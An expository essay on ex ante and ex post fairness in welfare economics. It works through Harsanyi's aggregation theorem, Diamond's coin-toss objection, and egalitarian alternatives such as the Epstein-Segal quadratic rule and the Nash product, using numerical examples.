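# Ex ante and ex post fairness: Diamond's objection to utilitarian aggregation

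## Harsanyi's theorem and the two moments at which a gamble can be judged

Ex ante and ex post fairness are two standards for judging how a risky choice treats the people it affects. Ex ante fairness concerns the chances people have before the outcome is known, while ex post fairness concerns what they have afterwards. A hospital that draws lots between two patients for its last ventilator treats them equally ex ante but very unequally ex post. Economists and philosophers have disagreed since the 1960s about which moment matters for fairness.

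In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, John Harsanyi (1955) argued that a group that ranks gambles by expected utility and respects the expected utility of each of its members must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that such a sum is indifferent between giving a prize to one person and tossing a coin for it. Whether to judge a gamble before or after its outcome is known also matters in acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot interact and who each act on what they infer about how the other decides. A compromise that looked good to every party beforehand may leave one of them with nothing in the actual world.

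### Prospects, utilities and axioms

A prospect assigns a utility to each person in each possible state of the world, and each state has a probability. For example, if rain and sunshine are equally likely, a person who goes out alone without an umbrella faces a prospect with an even chance of getting wet or staying dry.

These utilities are named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derived them from preferences between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the construction with an example about someone who likes bananas most and coconuts least. If a strawberry for certain is exactly as good for this person as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, the strawberry has utility 0.6 on a scale from 0 for the coconut to 1 for the banana. On this scale, the utility of any gamble equals its expected utility,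 which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Choosing different endpoints stretches and shifts the numbers, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but doesn't change the ranking of gambles.

Such a scale exists only if the person's ranking of gambles satisfies four axioms. The ranking must be complete, so that any two gambles are comparable, and transitive. It must also be continuous, which roughly means that no outcome is so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs every gain. The fourth axiom, independence, has drawn most of the criticism. As Hosoya (2023) formulates it in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, if gamble P is better than gamble Q, then a mixture of P with any third gamble R is better than a mixture of Q with R, provided that R has the same probability (less than one) in both. For example, someone who prefers a banana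 to a strawberry should prefer an even chance of a banana or a coconut to an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut.

Statewise dominance is a weaker requirement than ranking prospects by expected utility. It says that if one prospect's outcome is at least as good as another's in every state, then the first prospect is at least as good as the second. A walker who will be no worse off with an umbrella, whether or not it rains, can take it without checking the forecast. Anyone who ranks by expected utility obeys dominance, because a sum cannot be smaller if none of its terms is smaller. The reverse does not hold, and Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, note that many theories that reject expected utility still include dominance. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, argues for dominance by imagining an adviser who shares the decision-maker's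 values and knows the true state. If the adviser would recommend the same prospect in every state, the decision-maker can work out the recommendation without knowing the state, and has no reason to go against it.

These axioms govern a single ranking, so Harsanyi needed a further principle to connect the group's ranking with its members' rankings. He used ex ante Pareto, under which a prospect is better if it gives everyone a higher expected utility. If a joint venture raises Ann's expected utility from 1 to 2 and Bob's from 1 to 3, the venture is better, even though one of them may end up worse off. The principle has several versions of different strengths. Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent between two prospects if every member is. Strong Pareto adds that a prospect is better whenever it is better for at least one person and worse for nobody.

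### The aggregation theorem

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give an exact statement. Take a set of lotteries, that is, of probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose that each of n people ranks these lotteries in accordance with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, that the group's ranking obeys the same axioms, and that Pareto indifference holds. Choose any von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions v₁, …, vₙ for the people and v for the group. Then there are real numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

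v(p) = a₁v₁(p) + … + aₙvₙ(p) + b.

Under Strong Pareto, there are positive weights a₁, …, aₙ. They are unique exactly when the people's utility functions are affinely independent, meaning that no person's function is a weighted combination of the others' plus a constant. For example, if Ann and Bob have identical functions, only the sum of their weights matters.

The proof has two main steps. Suppose each person's expected utility is the same under two lotteries. Then everyone is indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference the group is too, and v takes the same value at both. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list of individual expected utilities, so v(p) = F(v₁(p), …, vₙ(p)) for some function F.

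Now take two lotteries p and q, and let a random device pick p with probability t and q otherwise. Because each person ranks by expected utility, each person's utility for the mixture is t times the utility of p plus (1 − t) times the utility of q. The group ranks by expected utility as well, so the same holds for v. Write x and y for the two lists of individual utilities. It follows that

F(tx + (1 − t)y) = tF(x) + (1 − t)F(y).

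The equation means that the group's utility changes linearly as the individual utilities move in a straight line from x to y. The attainable lists form a convex set, since any mixture of two lotteries is itself a lottery, and a function that preserves mixtures on a convex set must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. If the group ranked prospects by the sum of the square roots of people's expected utilities, for example, F would curve between x and y and the equation would fail. The additive form therefore comes from applying expected utility to both the individuals and the group, while Pareto makes the group's utility depend only on the individuals' utilities.

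*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes Harsanyi's own proof as containing a mistake, which led to a series of repairs. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace the mistake to an unstated assumption that any outcome for one person can be combined with any outcome for another. Michael Resnik pointed this out in 1983, but Harsanyi did not state the assumption until 1992. The theorem holds without it, as shown above, though the weights may then not be unique.

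Harsanyi's result is also robust in other ways, so a critic who loosens one of his premises a little is unlikely to avoid the sum. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), a group that violates the Pareto principle only slightly still has a utility function close to a weighted sum. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, derive an expected sum of utilities from weak dominance conditions applied across both risks and individuals.

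The condition that everybody uses the same probabilities is fragile, however. Mongin and Pivato describe a bet that pays A 20 in one state and costs A 10 in the other, with B's payoffs reversed. Each puts a probability of 0.6 on the state that favours them. Each therefore expects a gain of 8 and wants the bet, but only because they disagree about the facts. Mongin proved in 1995 that Harsanyi's conditions contradict each other when people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities but agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prospects. The standard examples in the fairness debate use a fair coin because nobody disputes its odds, so this problem cannot arise.

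### What the theorem leaves open

The premises do not imply that the weights are equal. The weights mean little on their own, since doubling all the numbers on Ann's scale halves her weight without changing anyone's preferences. Fixing them requires specifying how Ann's units compare with Bob's. A principle of impartiality then implies that the weights are equal, because if 4 for Ann and 0 for Bob is exactly as good as 0 for Ann and 4 for Bob, four times Ann's weight equals four times Bob's.

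A longer dispute concerns whether the utilities in the theorem measure well-being, which is what utilitarians want to sum. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities describe how people rank gambles, and that nobody had shown that they measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a case in which utility is the square root of well-being. Five units of well-being for each of two people then give a total utility of about 4.5, against about 3.2 for ten units to one person and none to the other. Harsanyi's theorem holds in such a society, yet the resulting view gives priority to the worse off. On their reading, the theorem establishes a link between attitudes to risk and attitudes to inequality, so that if it is right to be neutral about risks in one's own well-being, it is also right to be neutral about how well-being is distributed between people.

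Harsanyi's defenders have tried to close the gap in different ways. Fleurbaey and Mongin start from a classical utilitarian who sums independently given utilities over sure outcomes. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that obeys Harsanyi's conditions, and prove that the summed utilities must then be von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Hosoya proves a similar result for a utility that measures the intensity of improvements, but takes it to show that one of Harsanyi's axioms is far stronger than it looks. Greaves argues in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the dispute is largely about words, because "well-being" did not pick out one precise quantity before decision theory.

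The fairness debate can go ahead without an answer. Fleurbaey, for instance, assumes that the utility numbers are measurable and comparable between people, whatever notion of advantage they stand for, and that a person's expected utility correctly measures their interests ex ante. The example below rests on the same assumptions.

### Four prospects for Ann and Bob

Someone tosses a fair coin. The table gives Ann's utility and then Bob's, under four different arrangements.

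| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann for certain | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 |
| Coin toss | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Common fate | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Safe share | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 |

Ann for certain and the coin toss each produce a total of 4 however the coin lands. Common fate produces a total of either 8 or 0, which averages 4. A utilitarian who weights Ann and Bob equally is therefore indifferent among these three options and ranks the safe share last.

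The three tied prospects differ in ways that the expected sum does not reflect. Judged ex ante, the coin toss and common fate are the same, since Ann and Bob each expect 2, while Ann for certain gives Bob no chance. Judged ex post, the coin toss is like Ann for certain, since one person has 4 and the other has nothing, and the two can differ only in who has the 4. Only common fate always leaves Ann and Bob equal. Diamond objected to the tie between Ann for certain and the coin toss.

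The table also gives a more concrete view of where the additive form comes from. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk build their proof around a comparison like the one between the coin toss and common fate. Each person has the same chance of the same utility in both, so by ex ante Pareto the two are equally good. Let W be the group's utility for an outcome. Since the group ranks by expected utility, half of W(4,4) plus half of W(0,0) has to equal half of W(4,0) plus half of W(0,4). Set W(0,0) at zero, and

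W(4,4) = W(4,0) + W(0,4).

The value of benefiting both people is the value of benefiting Ann alone plus the value of benefiting Bob alone, with nothing added for equality or subtracted for inequality. Anyone who thinks equality adds value has to deny either that the two gambles are equally good or that a group should rank them by expected utility.

### Coin toss against safe share

Independence is the most disputed of the axioms, but dropping it and keeping only statewise dominance is not enough to accommodate equality, as the safe share shows.

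Ann and Bob each expect 2 from the coin toss and 1.5 from the safe share, so the coin toss is better by ex ante Pareto. But a judge who dislikes inequality in final utilities might measure the goodness of an outcome by the sum of the square roots of the two utilities. On this measure, (4, 0) and (0, 4) both score 2, while (1.5, 1.5) scores about 2.45. The judge therefore considers the outcome of the toss worse than the safe share whichever way the coin lands. By statewise dominance, the safe share is then at least as good as the toss, which contradicts ex ante Pareto.

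The aversion to inequality needed for this contradiction can be measured by the equally distributed equivalent, the utility level which, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. With square roots, the equivalent of (4, 0) is 1, because (1, 1) also scores 2. Any judge who puts the equivalent below 1.5 runs into the contradiction. Such a judge is willing to give up a quarter of the total, accepting 3 instead of 4, to have it shared equally, which is a fairly strong preference. But a milder aversion leads to the same contradiction if the safe share is larger. For someone who puts the equivalent at 1.9, a safe share of 1.95 each is enough. Any strict aversion to the inequality in (4, 0) puts its equivalent below 2, and any safe share between that level and 2 produces the contradiction.

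Mongin and Pivato give a version in which nobody starts with nothing and the gambles differ little in expectation. In the first gamble, a coin toss decides whether A gets 9 and B gets 81 or the reverse, so each expects 45. In the second, the amounts are 25 and 64, so each expects 44.5. However the coin lands, the outcome scores 12 on the square-root measure in the first gamble and 13 in the second. The first gamble therefore gives each person half a point more in expectation but is certain to produce a worse distribution.

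Fleurbaey gives a larger example with the same structure. Suppose that climate change will either benefit the high latitudes and hurt the low ones or do the opposite, and nobody knows which. In either case, well-being will end up distributed much worse than it would have been without climate change. People's expected utilities need not fall, because each person might turn out to be on the winning side. Someone who looked only at expected utilities would then judge the change harmless, while knowing for certain that they will later judge its result a catastrophe.

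Weakening the Pareto principle helps less than one might expect. Fleurbaey considers a version that applies only when everyone in some group faces the same risk and everyone else faces none. This seems hard to reject, since nobody in the group can gain at another member's expense. Suppose that Ann and Bob would each have 2 for certain. If Ann alone is offered an even chance of 4.01 or 0.01, her expectation rises to 2.01 and Bob's situation does not change, so the restricted principle favours the offer. A shared gamble with an even chance of 2.99 each or 0.99 each gives them both an expectation of 1.99, so the principle favours the certain 2. Ann's solo gamble must then be better than the shared one. But the square-root judge, comparing (4.01, 2) with (2.99, 2.99) and (0.01, 2) with (0.99, 0.99), prefers the equal outcome in both states, so dominance again contradicts Pareto. Fleurbaey shows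 more generally that dominance and this restricted principle together commit a group to a weighted sum of expected utilities, a considerably stronger result than Harsanyi's.

Ex ante Pareto, statewise dominance and a sufficient aversion to final inequality are therefore inconsistent, even when everyone agrees on the odds. Utilitarians give up the aversion and hold that (4, 0) is better than (1.5, 1.5). Ex ante egalitarians, who care about inequality in people's expected utilities, keep Pareto and choose the coin toss, but they violate dominance if they also judge its outcomes worse than the safe share. Ex post egalitarians keep dominance and choose the safe share, although Ann and Bob would both prefer the coin toss.

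## Diamond's objection and the utilitarian defense

The safe share is a problem only for people who would give up part of the total to have it shared equally. Diamond's objection doesn't require giving up any of the total, because the two prospects he compared, a certain win for Ann and a coin toss, differ only in how the group picks the winner. The economist Robert Strotz had published a similar example in 1958 as a paradox about just income distribution. As Mongin and Pivato explain, Diamond used the example against Harsanyi's weighted sum.

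### From a tie to a coin toss

Ann and Bob have equal claims to a prize that only one of them can have, and it is worth 4 to either. The group therefore has no reason to prefer Ann's winning, (4, 0), to Bob's winning, (0, 4), or the reverse. Under independence, two equally good outcomes remain equally good when each is mixed, at the same odds, with the same third outcome. Here the third outcome is again Ann's winning, and the odds are even. Mixing Ann's winning with itself gives her the prize for certain, while mixing Bob's winning with Ann's winning gives the coin toss. The toss is therefore as good as giving Ann the prize outright.

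Yet the toss seems better, because it gives Bob what Diamond called a "fair shake". Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate the judgement with one donated kidney and two patients who have the same need, would benefit equally and have waited the same time. It is no better for one of them to get the kidney than for the other, but many people think the hospital should hold a lottery.

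Diamond rejected independence as a requirement on the group's preferences. He did not object to ex ante Pareto, which does not apply here because Ann and Bob disagree: moving from Ann for certain to the toss lowers Ann's expected utility from 4 to 2 and raises Bob's from 0 to 2. A group can prefer the toss and still respect Pareto everywhere. Suppose it ranks prospects by the sum of the square roots of people's expected utilities. Ann for certain then scores 2 and the toss about 2.83, and any change that raises everyone's expected utility also raises the score. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, turn the preference for the toss into an axiom. If a group is indifferent between two options, and one member strictly prefers the first while another strictly prefers the second, then the group strictly prefers an even lottery between them to either option. They keep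 Pareto and expected utility for individuals.

A utilitarian can also keep adding up individuals' values but stop measuring them by expected utility. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that an even chance of a kidney may be worth more to a patient than half the value of the kidney. If Ann and Bob each valued an even chance of the prize at 2.5, the toss would be worth 5 in total and would beat a direct gift. But if they disliked risk and valued the chance at 1.5, the toss would be worth only 3. It is odd for the fairness of a lottery to depend on how its participants feel about risk. Bradley and Stefánsson find that the most commonly defended rivals to expected utility support the lottery only under rather special assumptions about how the planner's attitudes relate to the patients'.

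Preferring the toss conflicts with statewise dominance as well as independence. If the coin lands heads, Ann wins, just as she would have without the toss. If it lands tails, Bob wins instead, which the group considers equally good. The toss and the direct gift therefore have equally good outcomes in every state, so by statewise dominance the two prospects are equally good. Anyone who prefers the toss must reject dominance too, or else deny, as the philosopher John Broome does, that losing a fair toss and being passed over are the same outcome for Bob.

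### Why unequal weights do not help

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, but no choice of weights makes the toss better than both of the alternatives. Let Ann's weight be a and Bob's b. Giving the prize to Ann is worth 4a, giving it to Bob is worth 4b, and the toss is worth 2a + 2b. The value of the toss is the average of the other two values, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. If Ann's weight is larger, the group should give her the prize.

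The objection also applies when the stakes are unequal. Suppose the prize is worth 4 to Ann and 8 to Bob, and Ann's weight is 2 and Bob's is 1. Giving the prize to either person adds 8 to the weighted sum, and so does tossing a coin between them. Epstein and Segal make the general point that a group that ranks options by expected utility gains nothing by mixing two options it considers equally good, whatever makes them equally good.

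A utilitarian can reply that indifference at least permits the toss, but it does so only when the two outcomes are exactly tied. If the prize is worth 4.01 to Ann and 4 to Bob, and their weights are equal, giving it to Ann yields 4.01 and tossing for it yields 4.005 in expectation, so the utilitarian must give it to Ann without a toss. Someone who thinks the toss is clearly better in the tied case is unlikely to think that a hundredth of a unit outweighs Bob's entire chance.

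The objection relies on how well off Ann and Bob are relative to each other, which does not affect the utilitarian ranking. If Bob's utility were 100 higher in every outcome, the choice would be between (4, 100) and (0, 104). The utilitarian ranking would stay the same, because Bob would have the extra 100 either way. But he would be so much better off than Ann that few people would insist on giving him a chance at the prize. Mongin and Pivato report that Amartya Sen noticed early on that Diamond's case is compelling only if we can compare how well off people are, whereas a utilitarian needs to compare only their gains and losses. Both comparisons are possible in the example of Ann and Bob.

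### Harsanyi's appeal to rationality

Diamond had allowed that independence might be a sound rule for individuals but wrong for a society. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people should meet higher standards of rationality when they act for others than when they act for themselves. His reply has some force, since a woman who bets her own savings on a hunch is foolish, but a trustee who does the same with a client's savings wrongs the client.

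Sen answered in 1976 that high standards need not include independence. The trustee has ignored evidence about the odds, which is a failing on any view of rationality. In an example by the economist Mark Machina, a mother could give a present to either of her two children but prefers to draw lots for it. Unlike the trustee, she knows the odds and has overlooked nothing. To call her irrational, one must first show that rationality requires independence, and Mongin and Pivato note that people use cases like this one to test whether it does.

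A better argument for independence starts from the fact that only one outcome of a lottery can occur. Epstein and Segal, who reject the axiom for societies, explain its appeal with a bottle of wine and a steak. Someone who is indifferent between the two might still prefer some of each to either alone, because they go well together. A lottery between them never delivers both, so the wine cannot improve the steak. In the same way, if the coin gives Ann the prize, the fact that Bob would have won on tails doesn't change what anybody has.

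Defenders of the coin toss can reply that although Ann and Bob cannot both have the prize, both can have a chance of it before the coin lands, and that this division is fair. This reply depends on whether a chance is worth having apart from the prize it may bring. If a chance is worth nothing to the person who loses, it is hard to see what the mother gains by drawing lots. But if fairness applies to chances themselves, she has a reason to draw lots that the comparison with wine and steak does not address. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, goes further and argues that a coin toss used to allocate a prize looks like a risky prospect but is a procedure, and that axioms for choosing among risks need not hold for choosing among procedures.

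### The lottery of birth

In another reply, Harsanyi granted for the sake of argument that chances matter. He said that everyone has already taken part in a great lottery, because accidents of birth and personal history decide so much of what happens to people. He asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be any fairer than that one. Seen from before birth, choosing Ann for certain favors neither person, since each had the same chance of turning out to be Ann.

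Harsanyi supported this with examples. Hardly anyone thinks it would be fairer to redistribute people's genes by lottery than to leave them as they are. Epstein and Segal agree, but they think the example is also a problem for utilitarians. They think nature has already held the lottery and a second one would make things worse, whereas a utilitarian has to be indifferent to the reshuffle, as Sen had pointed out. They add a harsher case in which organ transplants have become free and riskless. When somebody's organ fails, society can either leave that person with the loss or force a swap with someone picked at random. The expected sum of utilities is the same either way, yet most people would find the forced swap appalling.

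The appeal to birth would also justify rules that seem unfair. Suppose a hospital allocates kidneys in alphabetical order of first name. Ann always gets a kidney before Bob, although each had the same chance of an early name before their parents named them. Epstein and Segal discuss a similar rule for conscription, under which the army always drafts the green-eyed person rather than the blue-eyed one. Their axioms favour randomization but do not require it to be artificial, so they leave open whether the natural randomness of eye colour is enough. But nobody chooses their ancestry either, and a rule that favoured people of one ancestry would pass the same test. Harsanyi's reply therefore needs a further reason for rejecting that rule.

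In *The Equality of Lotteries*, Saunders argues that when only one person can have a good, a lottery is fair because it gives people with equal claims an equal chance as a surrogate for those claims. He argues that this can be a reason to prefer an artificial lottery to a natural one. Ann and Bob have their claims now, when everybody knows their names, and the alphabetical rule gives Bob no chance.

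### Lotteries valued for their effects

A utilitarian can also hold that lotteries are often the right way to decide because of their effects. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because there was no other way to guard against "partiality and oppression". Lotteries can also prevent resentment. Karni mentions that a fair draft may improve recruits' morale and therefore the army's performance. And if an official decides who gets a prize, the candidates have an incentive to spend time and money winning the official over, which would be pointless in a lottery.

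Utilitarians can count all of these effects. If resentment at being passed over would lower Bob's utility by one unit, giving the prize to Ann produces (4, −1), for a total of 3, which is less than the toss's total of 4. But Saunders notes that there was considerable public outcry when Brighton and Hove in England used a lottery to allocate school places. A utilitarian would count this anger against the lottery. Somebody who values equal chances for their own sake may regret the anger and still think the lottery was fair.

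One test of the defense is a case in which holding a lottery would have none of these effects. Ann and Bob are unconscious, and each needs the only available kidney. A computer will assign it either alphabetically, which means Ann gets it, or with a random number generator. Its programmers had no idea who the patients would be, and nobody will ever find out which method it used. There is no favouritism, nobody to lobby and nobody to resent the result. If lotteries are valuable only for their effects, there is no reason to prefer the random number generator. Many people who share Diamond's intuition will still think that Bob should have had a chance.

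A utilitarian might attribute this intuition to habit. In ordinary life, a hidden rule that always favours the same person is usually a sign of corruption, and people may remain suspicious even when told to assume there is none. This could well be part of the explanation, and it should lower one's confidence in the intuition somewhat. But one could say the same about moral judgements in most unusual cases, and the forced organ swap shows that utilitarians have to explain away more than one such judgement.

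The kidney case is also a good test of the exchange between Harsanyi and Sen. A programmer who chooses the random number generator ignores no evidence and wastes nothing, so it is hard to say which standard of rationality she violates, unless it is independence itself. Sen's rejoinder therefore holds, but it gives her no reason to randomize. That reason still has to come from Diamond's judgement that Bob is owed a chance.

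Karni's own proposal gives a different answer from Diamond's in this case. He builds fairness into Ann's and Bob's own preferences. In his example, winning for certain has utility 1, and a procedure that gives someone probability p of winning has utility √p for that person. An open coin toss is then worth about 0.71 to each of them, or 1.41 in total, compared with 1 for a direct gift. But he treats a toss that the participants know nothing about as an even mixture of two direct gifts, worth 0.5 to each and 1 in total. A mother who follows this sum therefore has a reason to toss the coin in front of her children but no reason to toss it without their knowledge, and the hidden random number generator is no better than alphabetical order.

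### Unequal chances and unequal outcomes

People may find utilitarianism insufficiently egalitarian for either of two reasons. First, a utilitarian does not care how a given total of expected utility is divided between people, so Ann for certain ties with the coin toss. Diamond's argument concerns only this division of chances. Second, a utilitarian does not care how final utilities are divided, so the coin toss ties with common fate, where Ann and Bob both get 4 or both get nothing.

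The two concerns can conflict. Mongin and Pivato take an example from Adler and Sanchirico's *Inequality and Uncertainty* (2006) in which one person gets 3 and the other gets 1, whatever happens. Compared with the coin toss, this split gives Ann and Bob less equal expectations but a more equal outcome. The table shows scores for this split and three of the earlier prospects. The second row is the sum of the square roots of people's expected utilities. The third is the equally distributed equivalent of each outcome, again calculated using square roots, averaged over heads and tails.

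| Score | Ann for certain | Coin toss | Common fate | Uneven split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Square roots of expected utilities | 2 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.73 |
| Average equally distributed equivalent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.87 |

Someone who ranks by the second row agrees with Diamond about the toss but is indifferent between the toss and common fate. Someone who ranks by the third row strongly prefers common fate to the toss but, like Harsanyi, is indifferent between tossing the coin and giving Ann the prize. They also disagree about the uneven split, which is worse than the toss by the second row and better by the third.

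Harsanyi advised anyone who found the sum too inegalitarian to give up his Pareto premise and keep the axioms of rationality. This is reasonable advice for people who care about final utilities, because their view already conflicts with Pareto over the safe share. It doesn't help Diamond, because someone who ranks by the second row never violates Pareto and prefers the toss only by giving up independence.

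## Ex ante egalitarianism: equalizing expected utilities

Ranking prospects by the square roots of people's expected utilities is one version of ex ante egalitarianism. Fleurbaey gives the general form as the sum

φ(E₁) + φ(E₂) + … + φ(Eₙ),

where Eᵢ is person i's expected utility and φ is a strictly concave function, meaning that its graph gets flatter as it rises. Since φ is increasing, every such rule satisfies ex ante Pareto. And because the graph flattens, an extra unit of expected utility counts for more when it goes to someone who expects little. With square roots, raising Ann's expectation from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the score, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only about 0.27.

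On this measure, giving Ann the whole 4 for certain scores 2, the safe share of 1.5 each scores 2.45, and the coin toss and common fate both score 2.83. A group that uses this measure will toss the coin if it can, and otherwise will prefer the safe share to giving Ann everything.

The measure also produces sensible results in two cases that are awkward for utilitarians. If the prize is worth 4.01 units to Ann and 4 to Bob, the best option is a lottery that gives Ann a 50.06% chance, so the extra hundredth of a unit barely affects Bob's prospects. If the prize is worth 4 units to each but Bob already has 100 units more than Ann, the best option is to give it to Ann without a lottery.

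### Epstein and Segal's quadratic rule

Many other functions respect Pareto and favour the toss. Epstein and Segal narrow the choice by replacing independence with a weaker axiom, mixture symmetry, which *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility* (Chew, Epstein and Segal, 1991) had proposed for individuals. Under mixture symmetry, a group that is indifferent between two prospects is also indifferent between a lottery with a one-third chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the second, and a lottery with those odds reversed. The same holds for any other odds.

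Epstein and Segal argue that a group that considers two prospects equally good has judged that the claims of the people who favour each one balance. Preferring a lottery that gives one prospect the better odds to the same lottery with the odds reversed would contradict that judgement. They add the axiom described earlier, under which an even lottery between two equally good prospects is better than either if people disagree about them. Together, the two axioms imply that even odds are better than any other odds.

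They do not extend the symmetry to lotteries over three equally good prospects. If the group were always indifferent to swapping the probabilities of two prospects while the third's stayed fixed, then every lottery between the first two would be equally good, because the third could be a copy of the second, and randomizing would again be worthless.

Their theorem assumes that individuals rank prospects by expected utility and that the group's ranking satisfies Strong Pareto and continuity. Under these assumptions, the two axioms hold exactly when the group ranks prospects by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, which is a weighted sum of those utilities, their squares and their pairwise products. The function must increase with each person's expected utility, and an even mixture of two different but equally good prospects must score higher than either.

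The easier half of the proof can be explained geometrically. As the odds of a lottery between two prospects change, people's expected utilities move along a straight line, and the graph of a quadratic function along a straight line is a parabola. If the two prospects have the same score, the parabola is symmetric about even odds, so reversing the odds doesn't change the score. If the parabola also opens downwards, the score is highest at even odds.

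An ex ante egalitarian can rank lotteries by the product of two people's expected utilities. The utility pairs (4, 1) and (2, 2) both have a product of 4. An even lottery between them gives expected utilities of (3, 1.5), with a product of 4.5. If one pair has a two-thirds chance and the other one-third, the product is about 4.44, whichever pair is more likely.

The sum of square roots violates mixture symmetry. The outcomes (4, 0) and (1, 1) both score 2, but a lottery between them scores 2.30 if (4, 0) has a three-quarters chance and 2.19 if (1, 1) does. The best lottery gives (4, 0) a two-thirds chance. That lottery doesn't seem obviously biased towards Ann, since she has 3 units at stake and Bob has only 1. Mixture symmetry is therefore more controversial than it looks in Diamond's example, where the stakes are equal.

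Epstein and Segal also give a version of their rule that treats everyone alike, for utilities that are positive and comparable between people. For two people it is

W = λ(E₁² + E₂²) + 2E₁E₂,

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. This amounts to ranking prospects by the square of the average expected utility minus a penalty for the variance between people. With λ at 0 the penalty is the whole variance, and with λ at ½ it is a third of it. In the limiting case where λ is 1, there is no penalty and W is the square of the total, so the ranking is utilitarian.

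| Prospect | Sum of square roots | W, λ = 0 | W, λ = ½ | W, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann for certain | 2 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Coin toss | 2.83 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Common fate | 2.83 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Safe share | 2.45 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 9 |

The toss is better than choosing Ann for certain whenever λ is below 1, however small the penalty for inequality, but the safe share is better than choosing Ann for certain only if λ is below about 0.39.

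### The Nash product

When λ is 0, W is twice the product of the two expected utilities. Economists call this product the Nash social welfare function, after John Nash's solution to the problem of how two bargainers should divide their gains. Its logarithm is log E₁ + log E₂. Since the logarithm is increasing and strictly concave, the Nash product is an ex ante egalitarian rule with φ = log.

The same is true for any number of people, but with three or more the product is no longer quadratic and can violate mixture symmetry. For example, (1, 1, 1) and (4, ½, ½) both have a product of 1, but a lottery between them has a product of 1.39 if the chance of the second is one-third and 1.33 if it is two-thirds.

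The product is attractive mainly because it doesn't require comparing Ann's units with Bob's. Doubling every number on Ann's scale doubles the score of every prospect and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the product does require a zero point for each person. In bargaining, this is usually the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if there is no deal.

Ignoring units is a drawback when people's stakes differ. If a prize is worth u to Ann and v to Bob, and Ann wins with probability p, the product of their expected utilities is p(1 − p)uv, which is largest at even odds whatever u and v are. In *Fair Bias*, Segal (2004) contrasts this with the sum of square roots, which is largest when people's chances are proportional to their stakes. If the prize is worth 30 to Ann and 15 to Bob, the square-root rule gives Ann a two-thirds chance, so she expects 20 and Bob expects 5. Giving Ann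 a one-third chance would equalize their expectations at 10 each. Both rules also give weight to the total, so neither equalizes expected utilities regardless of how much that lowers the total.

Segal prefers the square-root rule, partly because of a rescue case. A volcano is about to erupt on an island with 100 people at the north end and 50 at the south end, and a boat can make one trip to one end. If the boat has 50 seats, both rules send it north with probability two-thirds, which gives everyone a one-third chance of rescue. With 75 seats, a trip north saves 25 more people than a trip south, and the square-root rule raises the probability of going north to three-quarters. With 100 seats, it raises the probability to four-fifths. The Nash product keeps the probability at two-thirds in all three cases, even though a trip south with 100 seats would leave half of them empty.

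Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objects that under the Nash product a tiny change for someone very badly off can outweigh enormous changes for others. If Ann expects 0.01 and Bob expects 100, the product is 1. Raising Ann to 0.02 while cutting Bob to 51 increases the product to 1.02, so by this measure the group should accept the change. On the square-root measure, the same change lowers the score from 10.1 to about 7.3. The objection therefore counts more against the logarithm than against ex ante egalitarianism in general.

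### Garrabrant's argument from behind the veil

In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) argues for the Nash product by imagining people who choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will be. A utilitarian behind the veil maximizes the average of everyone's expected utility, weighted by the probability of being each person, while an egalitarian maximizes the expected utility of whoever has the least.

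The utilitarian and the egalitarian both need a common unit for people's utilities, and their choices depend heavily on which unit they use. If Cookie Monster gets an enormous number of units from every cookie, the utilitarian spends nearly everything on cookies. If Oscar the Grouch can never get more than a minuscule fraction of a unit, the egalitarian spends nearly everything on Oscar. The utilitarian also needs the probabilities of being each person, and the egalitarian needs a zero point for each person. Garrabrant is more hopeful about finding these probabilities and zero points than about finding the right units.

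He then shows that, given the probabilities and the zero points, some choice of units makes the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree. He assumes that both can use lotteries and that everyone can have positive utility at once. The proof starts with the prospect that maximizes the average logarithm of expected utility, or equivalently the Nash product with each person weighted by their probability. Changing someone's units only adds a constant to their logarithm, so the same prospect remains best. He can therefore choose units that give everyone an expected utility of 1 under this prospect.

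Suppose some other prospect had an average expected utility above 1. Mixing in a small chance of it would raise the average expected utility. Near 1, the logarithm rises at the same rate as utility, so the mixture would also raise the average logarithm, which is impossible because that average was already as high as it could be. So no prospect has an average above 1, and the utilitarian has no better option. The egalitarian has none either, because if everyone had more than 1, the average would also be above 1.

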